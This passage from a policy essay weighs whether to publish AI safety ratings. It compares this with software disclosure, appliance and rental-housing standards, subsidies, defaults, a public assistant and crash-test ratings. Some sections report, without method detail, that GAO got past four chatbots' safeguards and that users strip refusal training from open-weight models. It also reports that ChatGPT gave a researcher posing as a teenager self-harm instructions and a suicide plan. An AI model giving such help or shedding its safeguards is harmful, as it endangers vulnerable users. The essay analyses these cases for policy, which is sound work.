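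Security researchers mostly compromise by telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. An AI rater could likewise tell the developer first, test the model again after the deadline, and publish both results.

The case for publishing AI safety ratings is stronger than the case for publishing software flaws, for two reasons. First, attackers can often learn how to exploit a flaw from its description, whereas a safety score only identifies a weak model. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, shows how often a model failed but not the private test items that made it fail. Second, the provider of a closed model can change it for everyone at once, while many computer owners are slow to install software fixes.

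In another way, the comparison is too hopeful. Programmers can often repair a software flaw completely, but GAO got past the safeguards of all four chatbots with common techniques, which suggests a general weakness. A provider with a poor score may need months of retraining to improve it, and offenders could use the published result in the meantime. There is therefore a good case for naming a weak closed model if its provider can respond within the deadline, but a much weaker one otherwise.

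### Models that nobody can recall

If the model is open-weight, the outcome in the last row of the scam example may never happen, because offenders can keep the old version and run it without the provider's filters.

Users can also remove the safeguards themselves. Kale and colleagues note that people can easily reverse the training that makes an open-weight model refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared altered models with unaltered ones on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19% of the requests and the altered ones with 80%.

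An open-weight model's refusal score is less useful to offenders than it looks, because even a top-scoring model may refuse very little once somebody has altered it. Hiding the scores would therefore protect few people, and it would deprive deployers who run the original version of information they need.

An offender who has removed a model's safeguards is limited mainly by what the model can do, which depends on what its developer put into the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of several models. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could resist. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

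Leaving material out of the training data also works less well when a model can combine things it learned separately. Kale and colleagues tested this by training image models on harmless pictures of people with black hair and people with glasses, but never anyone with both. With 4,000 pictures of black hair and 64 of glasses, a model still produced the combination about 9% of the time when the researchers steered it towards both. This rose to 27% with 250 pictures of glasses. A developer who removes most of a harmful category may therefore leave enough for the model to produce the rest.

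To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

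Hacking probably relies so heavily on general programming skill that removing the attack material can't take away most of the ability. Still, removing it doubles the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, and an offender can't restore the lost skill just by switching off refusals. They would have to find suitable material and retrain the model, which takes more effort and expertise.

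Moonshot would get no credit for this on a refusal test. A rater could instead measure how much dangerous ability remains after someone removes the safeguards, which is closer to the risk of an open-weight release. Publishing each model's score by name would show offenders which model is most capable, though ordinary coding and science benchmarks already largely show this.

### Demand for altered models

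Many people download language models modified to weaken their safeguards, but it is hard to tell why from download figures. Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories of these models. The top 5% of suppliers accounted for more than 60% of the downloads, so most users seem to find the same few sources without the help of any rating.

There is a related demand for altered image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 publicly available model variants designed to imitate particular people, 96% of which targeted women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Their creators had altered the models to depict someone rather than to refuse less, but many signalled that the variants were meant for making sexual images without consent.

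Neither study shows how many of these users intended harm. Some people want a language model that refuses less because they write violent fiction, study extremism or are tired of needless refusals. One person may also download dozens of models and use none of them.

Figures on the harm are alarming, but they don't measure demand for altered models either. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports of AI-related child sexual exploitation to the American reporting centre in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. Part of such an increase can come from companies searching harder and reporting more. Kale and colleagues also cite a survey in which one in 17 American teenagers said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude. They state that most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open-source models, but give no figure or source.

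No published data seem to show whether any offender has chosen a model because of a safety rating. Providers of closed models could find out from the requests they receive. If harmful requests from new accounts jumped at a provider near the bottom of a new safety ranking in the weeks after it was published, but did not at providers near the top, the ranking would probably be the cause. For open-weight models, a researcher could check whether downloads of altered versions rise after a rating appears, but nobody would see what people then did with them.

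## Standards, subsidies and defaults for users of low-rated systems

Most people who use a low-rated model aren't looking for weak safeguards. A minimum standard, a subsidy, a safer default or a rating of the finished product could each protect some of them. Nearly all the measurements of how well these work come from appliances, rented homes, health insurance and cars.

### Minimum standards for washing machines

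A minimum standard bans the worst products, so it also protects people who ignore labels or never chose the product. But it may remove the cheapest products too. When the US Energy Department proposed stricter efficiency standards for washing machines, *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products*, a Mercatus Center critique, cited the department's own estimate that the new machines would cost 57% more.

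The standards took effect in 2004 and 2007. Spurlock and Fujita (2022), in *Equity implications of market structure and appliance energy efficiency regulation*, followed prices in sales data from 2002 to 2008. The least efficient group of machines became 30% more efficient with no significant change in average price, and the most efficient machines became cheaper.

Poorer households probably gained the most. The Energy Star label was available before the standards changed, but in 2009 households below the poverty line were only half as likely as others to have a washer with the label. Many were tenants who paid for the electricity used by a machine their landlord had probably chosen.

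One explanation is that manufacturers had deliberately kept cheap machines inefficient. Suppose buyers who value efficiency will pay $40 for each extra point of it, and a basic machine scores 2 while a premium one scores 10. The manufacturer can charge up to $320 more for the premium machine before those buyers choose the basic one. If a standard raises the basic machine's score to 5, the manufacturer can charge only up to $200 more. An AI provider that sold safety as a premium feature would have a similar reason to keep its free model less safe.

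Brucal and Roberts (2019), in *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?*, also found that quality-adjusted washer prices fell, particularly around the time standards changed. They credit competition from newer models. But new dryers also pushed down the prices of older dryers, even though there was no new dryer standard in those years, so the washer standards may not explain the whole fall.

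### England's minimum rating for rented homes

Rented homes allow a more direct comparison between a minimum standard and labels alone. Homes in England, Wales and Scotland have energy certificates graded from A to G. Since April 2018, landlords in England and Wales have needed at least an E for new tenancies, and since April 2020 for all tenancies, unless exempt. Scotland had no such minimum.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Evaluation of the Domestic Private Rented Sector Minimum Energy Efficiency Standard Regulations* (2026) treated new energy certificates as a sign that landlords had improved their rental properties. Between the two dates it compared, the share of F- and G-rated homes with a new certificate rose by 20.5 percentage points in England and Wales and by 6.5 in Scotland. These figures cover homes that started with an F or G and had a second certificate by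 August 2023.

| England and Wales compared with Scotland | All these homes | Rented out only since 2018 | Already rented out before 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of having at least an E | 3.5 times as high | 3.6 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| Efficiency score, from 1 to 100 | 1.1 points higher | 1.8 points higher | 2.9 points lower |
| Estimated yearly energy bill | £67 lower | £109 lower | £184 higher |

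Homes that were already rented out were more likely to reach an E than Scottish homes, but improved less on average. Their landlords may have stopped improving them once they reached an E, as refrigerator makers stopped at the Energy Star threshold. But Scotland had announced a similar standard, which the pandemic later delayed, so some Scottish landlords may have been preparing for it. The Scottish group also included some owner-occupiers, who save on their own bills when they improve their homes.

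Landlords seem to have paid most of the cost. Clara, Cocco and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Investments that Make our Homes Greener* that rents rose by 1% to 1.5%, too little to repay most landlords, who favoured cheap improvements such as low-energy lighting. Ferentinos, Gibberd and Guin (2023) found in *Stranded Houses?* that inefficient homes covered by the rule lost about £5,000 to £9,000 in value relative to efficient ones.

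There is little sign that England's minimum energy efficiency standard caused a housing shortage. In a survey, 9% of English landlords said they had sold a home or stopped letting it instead of improving it, but the number of privately rented homes in England stayed at about 4.6 million. Fuerst and Huang (2023), in *The Impact of Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards on the Private Rental Market*, found no significant sell-off and no sizable effect on rents in the cheapest third of the market. They caution that the groups they compared were on different trends before the rule.

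About 95% of rented homes met the rule in August 2023, but that figure overstates the rule's effect because most had never been below the standard. The government had expected the rule to affect 290,000 homes, and about 190,000 were still breaking it. The two counts come from different data, so they are only roughly comparable. Many landlords also told the evaluators that they had seen no enforcement.

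The rule also had the same flaw as the rating it used. A home's grade depends on the cost of its energy, so switching from electric heating to cheaper gas could improve the grade without a similar cut in carbon emissions. Clara and colleagues found that emissions improved less than efficiency. An AI standard based on refusals could similarly favour a model that refuses to help a worried pupil.

The government now plans to require the equivalent of a C by October 2030. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Improving the energy performance of privately rented homes* (2026) projects average savings of £210 a year for tenants in upgraded homes. Landlords won't have to spend more than £10,000 on a home, which limits their costs but may leave the worst homes below the standard.

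### AI safety duties that apply whatever the rating

AI companies already have some legal duties that don't depend on a rating. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerable groups, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices.

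These duties may do little for someone who becomes dependent on a companion app. In the European Policy Centre paper *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) points out that the harm happens in private conversations and that regulators would struggle to prove intent. Users can also become strongly attached to small models that fall below the computing threshold for the stricter duties.

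In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but specific duties for companion chatbots come from states. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

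None of these laws sets a maximum rate of harmful answers. Two apps could both have the required suicide procedure even if one gave ten times as many harmful answers as the other. The reminders may not help much, because a plain notice that a chatbot was AI had no detectable effect in the experiment on flattering chatbots.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that most proposed laws on companion bots address missing safeguards but neglect addictive design and the risk to children's social skills. It favours a public health approach and notes that makers of drugs and medical devices must prove safety before sale. Even existing law can be hard to apply. The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* found that several apps' terms placed their service under foreign law and ignored the EU and UK rules that protect their users.

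### Would a standard raise prices and favour large providers?

The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2016) told Congress that some appliance standards harm consumers by reducing choice and raising prices. The washing-machine results are good evidence against this for that market, but they may not carry over to AI. Fuel-economy standards for cars, for instance, have burdened poorer households more relative to their income, particularly through the price of used cars.

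Spurlock and Fujita attribute the difference partly to poorer people tending to buy the cheapest washers, which are usually the least efficient, but owning cars with all levels of fuel use. Cheaper AI models are not consistently less safe, at least on Gray Swan's test of cheating, so a standard would not necessarily help the poorest users most.

Required testing would favor large providers, which can spread the cost over more customers. The washing-machine study doesn't settle this objection, because six manufacturers already held more than 90% of that market. A regulator could pay for the tests. If 40 small providers each needed a $100,000 assessment, the regulator would spend $4 million, and the providers would pay only to fix the problems found. Exempting small providers would be cheaper but would leave their users with the risk.

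### Subsidies for the safer product

A subsidy helps people who want the safer product but can't afford it. But it moves the cost to taxpayers, and much of the money can go to people who don't need it. Under the 2009 Recovery Act, American states offered rebates on efficient appliances. Aldy and Houde, in *Consumers’ Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, found that 70% of people who claimed one would have bought the appliance anyway. Another 15% to 20% had only delayed their purchase by a few weeks to get the rebate.

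That leaves 10% to 15% whose choice the rebate may have changed. If each rebate were $100, the government would spend about $670 to $1,000 for each of those purchases. Buyers also used rebates to upgrade to higher-quality but less energy-efficient models. Aldy and Houde conclude that the programme probably had little effect on long-term energy demand.

A subsidy for safer AI could cost much less if it went only to users who couldn't otherwise afford it. In the hypothetical district where 170 schools bought a certified tutor and 30 couldn't afford it, suppose the tutor costs $2,000 a year. Subsidising all 200 schools would cost $400,000 a year, of which $340,000 would go to schools that had already bought it. Subsidising only the other 30 would cost $60,000 and cut their harmful answers from 600 a term to 60. The district would have to work out which schools couldn't pay, and schools just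 above the eligibility limit would get nothing.

Sellers may also keep part of a subsidy by raising their prices. Saltzman (2023), in *What Does a Public Option Do?*, modelled California's health insurance exchange and found that larger subsidies for private plans would increase premiums. A provider of certified AI tutors could similarly raise its prices if it knew the district was paying.

### Safer defaults

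Changing a default affects people who use whatever is already on the screen, and they don't have to read anything. OpenAI's 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model reached users this way. Changing a default can also be cheap for an employer or school.

But users sometimes want the old default back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, people who had formed emotional bonds with GPT-4o protested, and the company restored it within days. If the people most attached to a model are also the most exposed to its faults, a new default can leave much of the harm in place even when few people opt out of it.

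Suppose an AI tutor gives 1,000 pupils 100 harmful answers a term, half of them to 100 pupils who confide in it. A new default model that reduces everyone's risk to a tenth would cut the total to 10. If those 100 pupils switched back to the old model, the total would be 55, even though 90% of pupils kept the new one. The school could block the old model, but some pupils might then confide in a chatbot it can't supervise.

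An employer that chooses a default assistant for writing emails may also be choosing the one some staff turn to when they are distressed. Goutbeek notes that many people who come to treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist first used it for practical tasks.

App stores could protect more people by promoting safer apps or refusing to list those below a minimum standard. The British government considered a similar rule that would have required property websites to advertise only homes that met the energy standard. In January 2026 it decided to wait and see whether a new database would make compliance easier to check. App stores would also find compliance hard to check, because they would need to know which model each app uses and when that changes.

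### A publicly provided assistant

A government can also supply the default itself. South Korea plans to give its 51 million people a free chatbot with no usage limits, running on Korean models, from December 2026, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reports that Kakao, one of the companies involved, plans to put its version inside the messaging app KakaoTalk, which would reach many people who would never look for an AI assistant. The chatbot would make users safer only if it was safer than what they used before. The AI Safety Index can't show whether it is, because none of the nine companies it rates is Korean.

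In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2025) registered an experiment on how Americans would respond to a public AI assistant. About 5,000 adults would each make ten choices between hypothetical assistants, with the option of choosing none. Half would see only private assistants, and the other half would also see a public one. The assistants would vary in price, performance and conditions of access.

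Comparing the two groups should show whether a public assistant mainly attracts people who would otherwise choose no assistant or people who would otherwise choose one from a private company. The researchers planned to run the experiment from January to April 2026, but no results appear to be out yet. The registration doesn't list safety among the features that vary, so the results may not show whether people would switch to a public assistant because it was safer.

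In the meantime, there is some evidence from health insurance. Saltzman estimated that adding a public insurer lowered premiums in California and benefited disadvantaged groups the most. A public service with limited capacity could work less well. In *Luck Out or Outpay?*, Mekonnen (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that a private monopolist may restrict its own supply to make the free public service more crowded, so that people will pay more to avoid it. Expanding the public service can then leave consumers worse off. South Korea's promise of unlimited use would avoid this problem if the government can afford enough computing power.

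### Rating the product people use

A good score for a model doesn't guarantee a safe product. Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would test AI companions as consumers encounter them, including general chatbots that people use for emotional support. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars and published star ratings in Europe since 1997.

The body would compare how products respond to users in crisis, whether they flatter users, and whether they make people feel guilty for leaving. Its tests would have to include long conversations. When researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds, ChatGPT gave self-harm instructions within two minutes but produced a detailed suicide plan only after 65 minutes, which a test made up of single questions could have missed.

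Goutbeek wants the law to stop providers from obstructing these tests and to make them show consumers the results, as with energy labels on appliances. A parent could then see a score for the tutor itself without finding out which model it uses. The pupil still couldn't choose another tutor, but the school would find it harder to ignore a bad score that parents could see. The results could also help regulators enforce the legal minimum.

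Euro NCAP's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Cars with five stars had a 23% lower share of serious injuries than cars with two, which suggests that the tests measure real differences in safety, but not how much safer the ratings made cars. *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (van Ratingen, 2025) gives the organisation's figure of 135,000 lives it has helped save, but laws, roads and technology also changed over that time. The effect of a rating is clearer for the Rover 100, which got one star in 1997. Demand collapsed and Rover stopped making it.

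Goutbeek suggests that the EU's AI Office, a new nonprofit or a group of national governments could host the AI tests, but gives no budget. Testing 20 products with 50 long conversations in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 24,000 conversations. A children's AI safety institute launched in May 2026, also modelled on crash-test ratings, wants technology companies to provide some of its funding, according to Hajdari (2026). It would then need to prevent its funders from influencing its ratings.

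Euro NCAP (2025) plans to update its test procedures every three years, but a tutoring company can replace the model behind its app overnight. A useful AI label would therefore have to name the version tested. If the company changed the model, the label would have to lapse until someone had repeated at least the most important tests.
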